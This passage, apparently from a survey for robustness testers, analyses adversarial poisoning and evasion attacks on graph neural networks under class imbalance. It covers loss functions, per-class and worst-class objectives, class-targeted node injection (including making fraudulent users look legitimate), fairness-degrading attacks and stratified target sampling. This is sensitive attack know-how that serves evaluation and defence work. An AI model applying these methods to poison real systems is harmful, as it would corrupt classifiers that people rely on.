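Imagine 1,000 majority nodes and 100 minority nodes. In the majority, 800 nodes have a margin of 2, 100 have a margin of 0.5 and 100 have a margin of −2. In the minority, the numbers are 20, 20 and 60, so the model gets 90% of the majority right but only 40% of the minority. The attacker knows the true labels. Adding up the pulls gives each group's share of the total:

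| Group | Share of nodes | Share of pull, cross-entropy | Share of pull, tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct | 81.8% | 46.9% | 82.6% |
| Majority, wrong | 9.1% | 31.0% | 4.3% |
| Minority, correct | 3.6% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Minority, wrong | 5.5% | 18.6% | 2.6% |

The minority class makes up 9% of the nodes but accounts for 22% of the cross-entropy pull. Most of that pull comes from minority nodes that are already misclassified, where further edge changes cannot cause new errors, so the total alone doesn't show how much cross-entropy harms the class. With the tanh margin, the minority's total share falls to 13%, but the share from its correctly classified nodes triples. An attack with a margin loss can therefore change fewer edges near a rare class and still cause more of its nodes to be misclassified.

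I made up these margins, and a different spread would give different shares. If all 40 correct minority nodes had a margin of 2, the tanh margin's gradient at those nodes would be small. The shares also cover only the first edge change. As an attack with cross-entropy proceeds, the gradient from each newly misclassified node grows, which can lead the attack to change more edges at that node.

In tests, a cross-entropy attack may therefore understate how fragile a rare class is. The class's accuracy might hardly change because the attacker used the edge changes on nodes that the model already misclassified. An attack with a margin loss is a better default, although the rare class has few terms in that loss and so still counts for little unless the tester also weights the classes.

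### Experiments on the allocation of the budget

Liu, Luo and colleagues used the probability loss in a poisoning attack called GraD, which they tested on four graphs with 10% of the nodes labelled and a linear GCN as the surrogate. Metattack left the victim model with very high or very low confidence on many nodes, which is consistent with an attack that keeps targeting the same nodes. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes, so it had spread its changes over more nodes.

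Han, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, kept cross-entropy but multiplied each node's loss by

$$\alpha e^{-\beta m^2}$$

This weight is largest at the boundary and decreases on both sides. On Cora they set $\alpha$ to 4.5 for positive margins and 1 for negative ones, with $\beta = 1$, which further favored nodes that the attacker could still flip. They chose these values by searching for the strongest attack, which may inflate the results somewhat.

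A third approach is to pick the targets before the attack starts. In *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) filter out nodes that the model has probably misclassified, that have many neighbours, or that have large margins, and then use the whole budget on the rest. This left 276 targets on Cora. When attacked individually, 229 of them needed only one added edge and 47 needed two.

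The table shows the accuracy of a GCN after an attack changed 5% of the edges. The first two papers compare their attacks with the predicted-label version of Metattack. The third tests evasion and compares its attack with the greedy attack of Geisler and colleagues.

| Source | Graph | No attack | Existing attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | Cora | 81.7 | 75.8 | 71.4 |
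| Liu, Luo and colleagues | Citeseer | 69.9 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Han and colleagues | Cora | 84.6 | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| Han and colleagues | Citeseer | 74.0 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Cora | 82.0 | 68.9 | 66.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Citeseer | 71.5 | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pubmed | 79.2 | 29.6 | 30.0 |

None of the three papers breaks these results down by class, so a drop from 76.6% to 67.0% could come entirely from the large classes or mostly from the small ones.

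Better allocation strengthens attacks in some settings but not all. On Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, GraD did slightly worse than Metattack when the victim was GraphSAGE, another common GNN. Han and colleagues' weights added less than a percentage point on the same graph with a GCN as the victim. Even the advantage of the tanh margin depends on the setting. When Zhu and colleagues ran PGD attacks on a GCN, the tanh margin beat the Carlini–Wagner loss on Cora, leaving an accuracy of 72.3% against 75.8%. On Pubmed it did much worse, leaving 68.9% against 54.6% for the Carlini–Wagner loss. Running more than one loss and keeping the lowest accuracy for each class is safer.

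The choice of targets made a large difference to Zhu and colleagues' attack. Accuracy on Cora fell to 66.3% when they attacked weak nodes, but only to 75.5% when they deliberately attacked robust ones. However, their filters for choosing targets may work poorly for a rare class. The attacker does not have the true labels, so the first filter drops nodes with a small gap between the two highest scores, on the assumption that the model has misclassified them. This also drops minority nodes that the model narrowly gets right. A minority node that the model confidently assigns to the majority passes this filter, although it may fail the later one for large margins. A tester can check for this by comparing the number of targets in each class with the class sizes. If targets were spread in proportion to class size, the smallest class of Cora would have about 18 of the 276.

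An experiment in *EvA* (2025) comes closest to a breakdown by class. It compares an evolutionary search for edge changes with PR-BCD, the gradient attack of Geisler and colleagues. At a budget of 10%, averaged over ten runs, both attacks attached the most edges to the same class, but the evolutionary search spread them more evenly. The experiment did not count misclassified nodes, so it does not show whether that class also had the most errors. The evolutionary search also used more of its budget on nodes with large margins, yet it found the stronger attack. Always attacking the node with the smallest positive margin is therefore a good heuristic, but it can miss better combinations of edges.

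### Bias towards labelled nodes

In poisoning attacks, the position of the labels has a large effect on where the edges go. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted the changes on Citeseer with 10% of the nodes labelled and a budget of 5% of the edges:

| Attack | Between two labelled nodes | Between a labelled and an unlabelled node | Between two unlabelled nodes |
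|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| GraD | 6.0 | 175.0 | 0.5 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

This version of Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, so Metattack changed about 0.88 edges per labelled node and about 0.09 per unlabelled node. GraD has almost the same pattern, so a better loss does not remove the bias toward labelled nodes.

Yoon and colleagues trace the concentration of edge changes near labelled nodes to the meta-gradient, which adds an edge's direct effect on the predictions to its effect on the training of the surrogate. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so edges near them dominate the training effect. When the researchers removed this effect by freezing the surrogate's weights, the changes spread out, but the attack became weaker. The concentration therefore partly explains why Metattack is effective. This advantage is fragile, however.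 Zhan and Pei (2024), in *Dealing with the Unevenness*, found that training the network on the validation set severely weakened such attacks.

When classes are imbalanced, this bias means label counts can matter more than class sizes for where a poisoning attack changes edges. If Metattack attached edges to labelled papers equally often in each class of the standard Cora split, a paper in the smallest class would be about 4.5 times as likely to be one of those labelled endpoints as a paper in the largest. If one class has 20 labels and another has 2, the minority class has few labelled nodes to attack, but each strongly influences the model's weights, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is stronger. A tester should compare the changed edges with each class's share of the labels as well as its share of the nodes.

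To reduce the bias, Yoon and colleagues add a contrastive loss to the surrogate's training. For unlabelled nodes, this loss rewards the surrogate for giving a node similar outputs in the original graph and in a slightly altered copy, and outputs that differ from those of other nodes. Their attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 75.3%, compared with 76.9% for Metattack, and on Cora-ML to 75.7%, compared with 76.4%. The Cora-ML difference is smaller than the variation between runs. These accuracies are again over all test nodes, not per class. The theorem that justifies the added loss also assumes balanced classes, so it does not apply to imbalanced graphs.

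### Wrong pseudo-labels

The predicted labels in Metattack's loss, often called pseudo-labels, cause a further problem when classes are imbalanced. The attacker tries to push each node's prediction away from its pseudo-label, so if the surrogate has misclassified a minority-class node as majority-class, the attack can correct the error.

The averaging model from the previous section shows how this happens. Take a minority node with ten neighbours, half of them from its own class. Its score is 0, so with the boundary shifted to 0.2, the surrogate classifies it as a majority node. To the attacker, it looks like an ideal target because it is close to the boundary, so the attacker connects it to minority nodes. After three such edges, its score is 3/13, or 0.23, and the model classifies it correctly, so the attacker has used three edges to raise accuracy. Because these edges join nodes of the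 same true class, they also help the model classify the nodes at the other end.

Skew makes this error more common because the surrogate is least accurate on the minority class. The worked example with 1,000 and 100 nodes assumed that the attacker knew the true labels. If the attacker uses pseudo-labels instead, every node initially appears to be correctly classified, and the 60 misclassified minority nodes appear to have a margin of 2 instead of −2. With cross-entropy, the pull of these 60 nodes, which helps the classifier, is 72% as large as the pull of the 40 correct minority nodes, which harms it. The same ratio for the majority class is 9%. With the tanh margin, the ratios fall to 25% for the minority and 5% for the majority.

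A margin loss does not reliably fix this, though. If the 60 nodes were wrong by only 0.5, the helpful pull on the minority would be more than twice the harmful pull under either loss, and the ratio would be slightly higher with the tanh margin. A poisoning attack could then lower overall accuracy while raising accuracy on the rare class. Nobody seems to have tested for this.

*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) criticises pseudo-labels because a single hard label hides the surrogate's uncertainty and can amplify its mistakes, and because labels from the clean graph become outdated as the attack proceeds. Its attack, MetaDist, replaces hard labels with class probabilities from one surrogate (the teacher). The attacker looks for edge changes that make the predictions of a second surrogate (the student), trained on the altered graph, differ as much as possible from the teacher's. The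 teacher takes a small training step after each edge change to keep its probabilities current.

They measure disagreement by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p$ holds the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's. Like the probability loss, it pulls mostly on uncertain nodes and hardly at all on confident ones, whether right or wrong. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 67.2%, compared with 69.5% for GraD and 75.2% for Metattack. On Citeseer it fell to 57.6%, compared with 60.5% and 68.3%. Peng and Xu do not report results by class either.

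Their ablation suggests that most of the gain came from the shape of the loss. When they kept the soft labels and updated teacher but used the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the most weight to confident errors, accuracy on Cora was 75.0%, almost the same as under Metattack. Comparisons across papers need even more caution. Under GraD with a 5% budget, a GCN's accuracy on Cora was 69.5% in Peng and Xu's tests, 71.4% in those of GraD's inventors, and 76.8% in those of Yoon and colleagues. This spread is larger than many of the improvements the papers report.

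Soft labels should reduce, but not remove, the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose the teacher gives a minority node a probability of 0.55 for the majority class and 0.45 for the minority class. Making the student certain of the majority class would give a divergence of $\log(1/0.55)$, or 0.60, and making it certain of the minority class would give 0.80. The attacker still gains more by moving the student to the correct class, though the difference is smaller than with a hard label. If the teacher is confidently wrong, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the divergences are 0.05 and 3.00, and soft labels hardly help.

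A tester who has the true labels can avoid the attacker's labelling errors by using the true labels in the attack loss. This gives the attacker more knowledge than a grey-box attacker would have, so it tests the worst case. Running the attack once with true labels and once with predicted labels shows how much of a rare class's apparent robustness comes from those errors.

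## Attack objectives adapted to imbalance or aimed at one class

If an ordinary untargeted attack leaves a rare class mostly unharmed, the class may be robust, or errors in other classes may have been easier to cause. A tester can distinguish these explanations by changing the attack objective to give errors in the rare class more weight or to count only those errors. No published structural attack appears to weight its loss by class size, so the class-averaged and worst-class objectives below are proposals for a test. Attacks on one chosen class exist, but those with detailed results inject new nodes or alter features instead of rewiring existing edges.

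### What the attacker maximises

Let $V_c$ be the nodes of class $c$, $n_c$ their number, $C$ the number of classes and $N$ the number of nodes. As before, $\ell$ is a loss that grows as a node's margin $m_v$ falls.

| Objective | Formula | What the test reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_v \ell(m_v)$ | how far accuracy can fall |
| Class-averaged | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{v \in V_c} \ell(m_v)$ | how far balanced accuracy can fall |
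| Worst class | $\max_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{v \in V_c} \ell(m_v)$ | the lowest accuracy an attacker can force on any class |
| Named class $t$ | $\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{v \in V_t} \ell(m_v)$ | how far the accuracy of class $t$ can fall |

The weight $1/n_c$ follows from the definition of balanced accuracy, which falls by $1/(Cn_c)$ with each additional error in class $c$. With 950 majority and 50 minority nodes, an error in the minority class lowers balanced accuracy by one percentage point, and an error in the majority class lowers it by about 0.05 points.

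Defenders already use weights of this kind. *Overcoming Class Imbalance*, for example, gives more weight in its training loss to nodes from classes with few labels. For an attack, however, $n_c$ must count the class-$c$ nodes on which the tester measures the damage, not the labeled nodes. On the standard Cora split, every class has 20 labels, so weights based on label counts would all be equal and would not correct for any imbalance among the nodes being tested.

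The most closely related attacks balance something other than the damage across classes. Han and colleagues weight nodes by margin, not class. *Dagger* draws minority nodes repeatedly so that every class supplies as many nodes per training round as the largest one, but this balances the attacker's copy of the model, not the damage. An attacker who changes the graph's structure might still use this oversampling to get better pseudo-labels for a rare class. In image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) treats attacks on pixel accuracy and attacks on mean intersection over union, a measure averaged over classes, as separate design problems.

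To optimise the worst-class objective, the tester can run one named-class attack per class and keep the lowest accuracy on a targeted class, which takes seven runs on Cora. This works because the attacker maximises over both graphs and classes, and the order of two maxima doesn't matter. A class that the model already gets mostly wrong may have the lowest accuracy even without an attack, so the tester should report its clean accuracy alongside its accuracy under attack.

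### When class weights change the attack

In the earlier example of 950 majority and 50 minority nodes, all nodes are correctly classified at first, and we assume that every node in a class takes the same number of edge changes to misclassify. In the averaging model with a shifted boundary, a minority node took 4 edges and a majority node 11. An attacker trying to lower plain accuracy therefore already prefers the minority, which yields 2.75 times as many errors per edge. Class weights raise this preference to about 52 to 1, but the attacker targets the minority with or without them.

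Now suppose that a minority node costs 12 edges and a majority node 3, perhaps because the minority is tightly connected. The plain attacker prefers the majority 4 to 1 per edge. The class-averaged attacker counts each minority error 19 times as heavily and so prefers the minority 4.75 to 1. With a budget of 120 edges, the results are:

| Edges per minority node | Edges per majority node | Objective | New errors | Drop in accuracy | Drop in balanced accuracy |
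|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | plain | 30 minority | 3.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 4 | 11 | class-averaged | 30 minority | 3.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 12 | 3 | plain | 40 majority | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 12 | 3 | class-averaged | 10 minority | 1.0 point | 10.0 points |

In general, the weights change the attacker's choice only if attacking a minority node takes more edges than attacking a majority node, but less than $\rho$ times as many, where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio (here 19). If minority nodes take fewer edges, the plain attack already targets them. If they take more than 19 times as many, even the class-averaged attacker does not target them.

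The example assumes that each added edge helps misclassify only one node, which exaggerates the conflict between the two objectives. In the averaging model, 120 added edges could cause all 50 nodes to be misclassified by joining 10 minority nodes to 40 majority nodes, with 12 edges at each minority node and 3 at each majority node. Few combinations this convenient may be available in a real attack, but the two objectives can coincide more often than the number of edges needed per node suggests.

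A tester can measure whether an ordinary attack overlooks easy minority nodes. Some nodes are misclassified after gaining a single fake neighbour, and Zhu and colleagues propose a hit rate that measures the share of these nodes an attack targets. They compute it over the whole graph, but a tester could also compute it for each class. A low hit rate in the minority would be a good reason to run the class-averaged attack as well.

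Even with class weights, cross-entropy wastes edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified. In the earlier example with 1,000 majority and 100 minority nodes, class-weighted cross-entropy puts 62% of the total pull on the 60 misclassified minority nodes and only 12% on the 40 correctly classified ones. The tanh margin puts 12% on the misclassified minority nodes and 48% on the correctly classified ones.

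### Setting up the test in existing code

PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, includes the PR-BCD attack of Geisler and colleagues. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*, the built-in losses all take a plain mean over nodes, but users can supply their own loss function. The `idx_attack` option restricts the loss to listed nodes, which is enough to target a single class.

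The scale of the loss affects PR-BCD because the attack changes its edge weights by the gradient times a learning rate. The weights $1/(Cn_c)$ add up to 1, like those of a plain mean, but leaving out the $1/C$ would make the steps on Cora seven times as large. Restricting the attack to a small class, such as 50 of 1,000 nodes, makes each node's gradient 20 times as large as in the mean over the whole graph. Testers should retune the learning rate for each objective, or comparisons between objectives may reflect step size.

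The code also uses a separate metric to decide which set of edges to keep. By default, this metric is the loss. If a tester replaces it with the overall error rate, the attack will still optimise the loss but will select the set of edges by error rate.

The library's masked cross-entropy averages over the nodes that are still correctly classified, so applying it class by class would give each remaining node more weight as others are misclassified. To keep each node's weight at $1/n_c$, the tester has to sum the losses and divide by the original class size. When no correctly classified node is left, the function switches to the cross-entropy of all the nodes it was given. This rarely happens on a whole graph, but it easily can in a class of 20 nodes, and the attack would then keep changing edges to target a class whose nodes are all misclassified already.

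### One class as the target

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) describes targeted poisoning as a special case of untargeted poisoning in which the target nodes are restricted, and notes that such an attack may barely lower overall accuracy.

An attacker may also want to limit the damage elsewhere. The loss in *Cluster Attack* (2021), which injects fake nodes, has the form

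$$\sum_{v \in \Phi} \ell(v) + \lambda \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(\Phi)} \ell_{\mathcal{N}}(v)$$

The attacker minimises this sum, so $\ell$ here is small when a node in the victim set $\Phi$ is misclassified or close to it. The second term penalises changed predictions among nearby nodes. If $\Phi$ is a rare class, setting $\lambda = 0$ shows how much harm is possible, and a larger $\lambda$ shows how much of that harm an attacker can cause without changing the predictions for nearby nodes.

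Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023), in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, present an attack called NICKI that poisons the graph to make the model misclassify one class. Among their motives is getting fraudulent users labelled as legitimate. The attacker adds $k$ new nodes and tries to move the nodes of a target class $t$ into a chosen base class $b$:

$$\max \sum_{v \in V_t} \mathbb{1}\left[g_{\theta'}(G', v) = b\right]$$

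Here $G'$ is the graph with the new nodes, and $g_{\theta'}$ is the classifier trained on it. NICKI first encodes the new nodes as if they were linked to the whole graph. One small network scores their possible features and another scores their possible edges, and the attack switches on the highest-scoring ones within the budget. It then retrains a surrogate and repeats.

The loss that guides this search pulls the surrogate's outputs for the injected nodes towards the average output of the target class, rather than counting errors. The injected nodes are in the training set with the base class as their label, so the retrained model learns to assign the region around that average, including the real target nodes, to the base class. A variant called NICKI (hide) makes this label more believable by starting the new nodes with features and edges typical of the base class.

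The number of injected nodes is $r|V_t|$, so it grows with the size of the target class, and each injected node has about as many edges as an average node. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the target class alone. AFGSM is an older injection attack that Sharma and colleagues adapted by summing its scores over all target nodes.

| Graph | No attack | NICKI, r = 0.03 | NICKI, r = 0.15 | NICKI (hide), r = 0.15 | AFGSM, r = 0.15 |
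|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| Citeseer | 74.0 | 66.3 | 45.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Polblogs | 93.2 | 81.6 | 65.2 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| Reddit | 93.5 | 89.5 | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.4 |

NICKI is much stronger than AFGSM, but AFGSM's formula was built for single targets. Sharma and colleagues also kept the NICKI graph with the lowest accuracy out of 50 training rounds, which may exaggerate the attack's strength. Most of the effect also depends on the base-class label being accepted for nodes that don't resemble that class. When the attack hid its nodes by making them resemble the class, it barely changed a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer. It did far more damage to GNNGuard, a defence that prunes edges between dissimilar nodes. At $r = 0.10$, accuracy on the target class of Citeseer fell from 89.7% to zero. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the defence removed harmless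 edges instead of the attacker's.

These experiments provide little evidence about rare classes. By default, Sharma and colleagues required the target class to have at least 100 test nodes, so that the attacker would have enough nodes even at small values of $r$. The accuracies for Cora are all multiples of 1/359, which implies about 359 target nodes among some 2,170 test nodes, slightly more than an average class would have. In four other experiments on Cora, with $r = 0.07$ and randomly chosen pairs of classes, the drop in accuracy on the target class varied widely with the pair, at 31, 12, 2 and 14 points. Sharma and colleagues do not relate these differences to class size.

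The attack also creates class imbalance. With 10% of the nodes labelled for training and $r = 0.15$, there are about 1.5 injected nodes, all labelled as the base class, for every labelled node of the target class. Part of the damage could come from this change in label counts. But randomly wired injected nodes lowered accuracy on Cora only to 79.9%, so the change explains little of the damage if those nodes were labelled the same way.

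Whether an attack budget is fixed or proportional to class size can change which class looks weaker. In the example where it takes 12 edges to misclassify a minority node and 3 to misclassify a majority node, an attacker with a fixed budget of 120 edges can misclassify 20% of the minority or 4% of the majority. With 1.2 edges per node of the target class, the attacker gets 60 edges for the minority and 1,140 for the majority, enough to misclassify 10% and 40%. A fixed budget is suited to finding which class an attacker with given resources could harm most, while a proportional budget is suited to comparing how hard individual nodes are to attack. Researchers reporting a worst-class test should state which budget they used.

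### Out of a class or into it

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims that are easy to confuse when testing a single class. A Type I attack lowers accuracy on a chosen label, and a Type II attack makes the model assign that label to nodes of other classes. Both are evasion attacks that change node features but not edges.

For each node with few enough neighbours to be a realistic target, GAIM uses a linear surrogate to work out how many nearby predictions would flip if the attacker changed a small share of that node's features. The attacker then alters the nodes that would cause the most flips. A Type I attack counts only flips away from a chosen label, and a Type II attack counts only flips into it. The same filter could score candidate edges, though Yang and colleagues did not try this.

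Type I attacks altered 1% of the nodes on Cora and 0.1% on Flickr, and reduced accuracy on the target labels by an average of 69.4% and 20.4%, respectively. The untargeted version lowered overall accuracy by about 22 and 9 percentage points on these graphs. Yang and colleagues show only the three most affected labels for each graph, which is useful for a worst-class test but probably overstates the harm to a typical class. They do not report how large the affected classes were.

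The Type I filter relies on predicted labels, so it can correct the model's errors, as Metattack's pseudo-labels can. A tester should filter by the true labels instead.

Type II attacks had somewhat weaker effects, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of moving a node to one particular label. *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (2020) describes an edge-based attack with a similar aim. An attacker who controls a small number of nodes can make a GCN assign any victim node to a specified class by changing a few of the victim's edges.

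None of the four objectives in the first table measures the harm of pushing nodes into a rare class. If an attacker moves 50 of the 950 majority nodes into the minority class, minority accuracy does not change and balanced accuracy falls by only 2.6 points, but half of the nodes the model now assigns to the minority are wrong. In fraud detection, these would be false alarms about genuine users. Testers who care about false alarms should also record precision, the share of nodes assigned to a class that belong to it.

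### Attacks on group fairness

Research on fairness comes closest to a published class-averaged objective. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your Models Still Fair?*, present NIFA, a poisoning attack that injects nodes to make a GNN treat two groups of people differently. One of its losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SP} = -\left\| \frac{1}{|V_0|}\sum_{u \in V_0} h_u - \frac{1}{|V_1|}\sum_{u \in V_1} h_u \right\|^2$$

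where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the training nodes of the two groups and $h_u$ is the model's output for node $u$. Minimising it drives the average outputs apart. Each group has its own average, so a group of 50 counts as much as a group of 950, just as a class does in the class-averaged attack. A related loss compares the groups within each true class.

The attack estimates how uncertain a GNN is about each node by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. It then links each injected node to uncertain nodes from a single group, which strengthens the flow of group-specific information. It also optimises the injected nodes' features. An ordinary classification loss keeps overall accuracy high so that the attack is harder to notice.

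Luo and colleagues tested the attack on two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and on DBLP, a co-authorship graph. They injected one node for every 100 labelled nodes. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model predicts a given class, and the opportunity gap is the difference in how often it correctly recognises members of a class. The table shows the percentages for a GCN before and after the attack.

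| Graph | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 71.2 → 70.5 | 7.1 → 17.4 | 5.1 → 15.6 |
| Pokec-n | 70.9 → 70.1 | 0.9 → 10.1 | 2.4 → 9.9 |
| DBLP | 95.9 → 93.4 | 3.8 → 13.5 | 1.9 → 20.3 |

The effect varied by model. For GraphSAGE on Pokec-z, the opportunity gap rose only from 3.5 to 4.2, less than the variation between runs. But the GCN results show that an attacker can do serious harm while barely changing accuracy, provided that the attack objective rewards that harm. By contrast, TDGIA, another injection attack but one aimed at accuracy, lowered accuracy on Pokec-z to 62.2% and shrank the opportunity gap to 0.8.

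Edge changes can widen these gaps too. In *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Cao and colleagues (2022) added links between nodes that differed in both group and class. This reduced fairness without a significant drop in accuracy. When Luo and colleagues ran this attack on Pokec-z, it raised the opportunity gap from 5.1 to 8.7 but slightly lowered the parity gap.

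The analogy with rare classes is limited. Luo and colleagues defined the groups by region on Pokec and by gender on DBLP. Such groups need not be rare, and each can contain members of every class. A wider gap between groups also doesn't show which group the attack harmed, since the model may have become better for one and worse for the other, whereas an attacker with a class-averaged objective gains only from errors. The edge patterns also differ, since NIFA keeps its injected nodes' links within one group, while the averaging model predicts that an attack on a class should connect it to other classes. Luo and colleagues advise model owners to monitor fairness measures as well as accuracy, because an attacker can count on them checking only accuracy. The same reasoning supports monitoring accuracy separately for each class.

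## Choosing target nodes and measuring success class by class

A tester can score an untargeted attack on every test node at once, but has to run a targeted attack separately for each node. Most studies of targeted attacks therefore cover only a few dozen nodes. If hardly any of them come from the rare class, readers can learn very little about that class from per-class results.

### How attack studies pick their targets

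The usual scheme for choosing target nodes comes from Zügner and colleagues' evaluation of Nettack. From the test nodes that their surrogate classified correctly, they took the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest and 20 more at random, and they repeated this for five random splits of the data. Ngo and colleagues call this scheme a de facto standard but describe exceptions. Targets for the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) were drawn at random based on their labels, but the evaluation code was not released. SGA, an attack that searches only a small part of the graph around the target, was tested on random targets without the high-margin and low-margin groups.

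In their own benchmark, published in May 2026, Ngo and colleagues attacked 50 nodes at a time: 10 each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and 10 chosen at random. They used five splits and three training runs per split. Including degree among the criteria lowered the measured misclassification rate by 15.0 percentage points on Pubmed, 7.5 on Citeseer and 6.9 on Cora, an average of 9.8.

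These effects are large compared with the differences between attacks. When Ngo and colleagues allowed one edge change in an evasion attack on a GCN, their six optimised attacks made it misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets on Cora. Adding the degree criterion had lowered each of those rates by 7 to 12 points. A change in target selection could therefore easily make an attack look stronger when it is not.

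The reason is that nodes with many neighbours resist a small number of edge changes. The benchmark gives misclassification rates by degree, averaged over three strong attacks and four GNNs without defences. Some of them are:

| Degree of target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 6 | 58% | 51% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
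| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The rates at degrees of 10 and above are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 47 points, but the overall trend is clear. This trend can distort comparisons between classes. If the minority targets on Cora had two neighbours each and the majority targets had eight, these rates would produce a 34-point gap between the classes even if class had no effect.

The budget rule can hide the same trend. When Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget of the target's degree plus two, 0.3% of targets with 1 to 5 neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100 were still classified correctly. With a budget this large, nearly every target is misclassified, so almost no difference between classes can appear.

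Ngo and colleagues object that Nettack's scheme for choosing target nodes does not cover "all classes of nodes", but by "classes" they mean structural types, such as high-degree nodes, rather than labels. Their appendices split the results by graph, model, attack, budget and degree, but apparently not by label.

### How often random targets miss the rare class

If 5% of the test nodes belong to the minority class, 40 random targets include two minority nodes on average, and 13% of such samples include none ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). The actual schemes include even fewer minority nodes because they draw only from correctly classified nodes and pick only some of their targets at random.

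If a test set has 950 majority and 50 minority nodes, and a model classifies 931 and 30 of them correctly, the minority makes up 3.1% of the eligible nodes. Nettack's 20 random targets would then include 0.6 minority nodes on average, with a 53% chance of including none. With the benchmark's 10 random targets, that chance rises to 73%. Repeating the draw over splits helps, but even 15 repetitions of the benchmark's scheme would yield only about five minority nodes among the random targets.

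The groups chosen by margin may include more minority nodes, but they can also bias the comparison between classes. If minority nodes tend to have small margins, they will fill much of the low-margin group and little of the high-margin group. The comparison would then mostly be between low-margin minority nodes and a mixture of low-margin and high-margin majority nodes, so the minority class would look fragile partly because of how the tester chose the targets.

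### A stratified sample

The remedy is to sample each class separately:

1. Train the victim model on the clean graph and list the test nodes it classifies correctly, by class.
2. Draw the same number of targets at random from each list. If a class has too few nodes, take all of them and report the number.
3. Record each target's degree, homophily and margin.
4. Attack the targets one at a time, restoring the original graph after each attack.
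5. Repeat with new splits and new training runs.

The number of targets to draw depends on the size of the difference that matters. With $n$ targets and a true success rate of $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The last column gives the smallest gap between two classes that is significant at the 5% level.

| Targets per class | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
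|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 10 points |

Thirty targets per class are enough to show that the model fails on most of a class under attack, but too few to rank classes whose attack success rates differ by 10 percentage points. Attacking the same 30 nodes again after retraining reduces the noise from training, but the sample is still only 30 nodes. If a class has only 30 eligible nodes and the tester attacks them all, the success rate is exact for that model on that test set, but how much it would change with another split or training run remains uncertain.

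To separate the effect of class from that of degree, the tester can sort the targets into a few degree ranges and compare classes within each range. This needs more targets, and some ranges may contain no minority nodes. I would still report both this degree-matched comparison and the unmatched one. The matched comparison is closer to the effect of class alone, while the unmatched one shows the overall risk to the class, including any that comes from having few neighbours.

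A stratified sample gives each class equal weight, so its pooled success rate is not the rate for the whole graph. Suppose an attack misclassifies 80% of the minority targets and none of the majority targets. The pooled rate is 40%, but weighting the classes by their numbers of correctly classified nodes, 30 minority and 931 majority, gives 2.5%.

Attacking the extra targets is practical on small graphs. In the benchmark, Nettack took about 63 seconds to attack 50 targets on Cora with a budget of five edges, so 30 targets in each of seven classes would take under five minutes per trained model. On Pubmed, 30 in each of three classes would take about 53 minutes. On the citation graph OGB-Arxiv, which has 169,343 papers in 40 classes, Nettack took about 21 minutes for a single target and a single edge, so 30 targets per class, or 1,200 in total, would take 17 days. SGA's search is much smaller,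 and it could attack the same 1,200 targets in about ten minutes.

The tester should also run more than one attack, because an attack that works in one kind of neighbourhood can fail in another. Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack had the best average rank of seven attacks on graphs with high homophily, but the second worst on graphs with low homophily. On Squirrel, a low-homophily graph, changing one edge with Nettack made a GCN misclassify 1.9% of the target nodes, compared with 62.4% for FGA. Nobody seems to have checked whether Nettack's success also varies with homophily between neighbourhoods of a single graph. If it does, a rare class with many neighbours from other classes could appear robust only because Nettack is the wrong attack for it. Counting a node as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds reduces this risk.

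At least one of the attacks should be cheap and simple. Ngo and colleagues built a nearly random baseline that tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge, and when adding one, prefers a partner with many neighbours. Against models with defences, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings. (Defended models also call for attacks adapted to the defence.)

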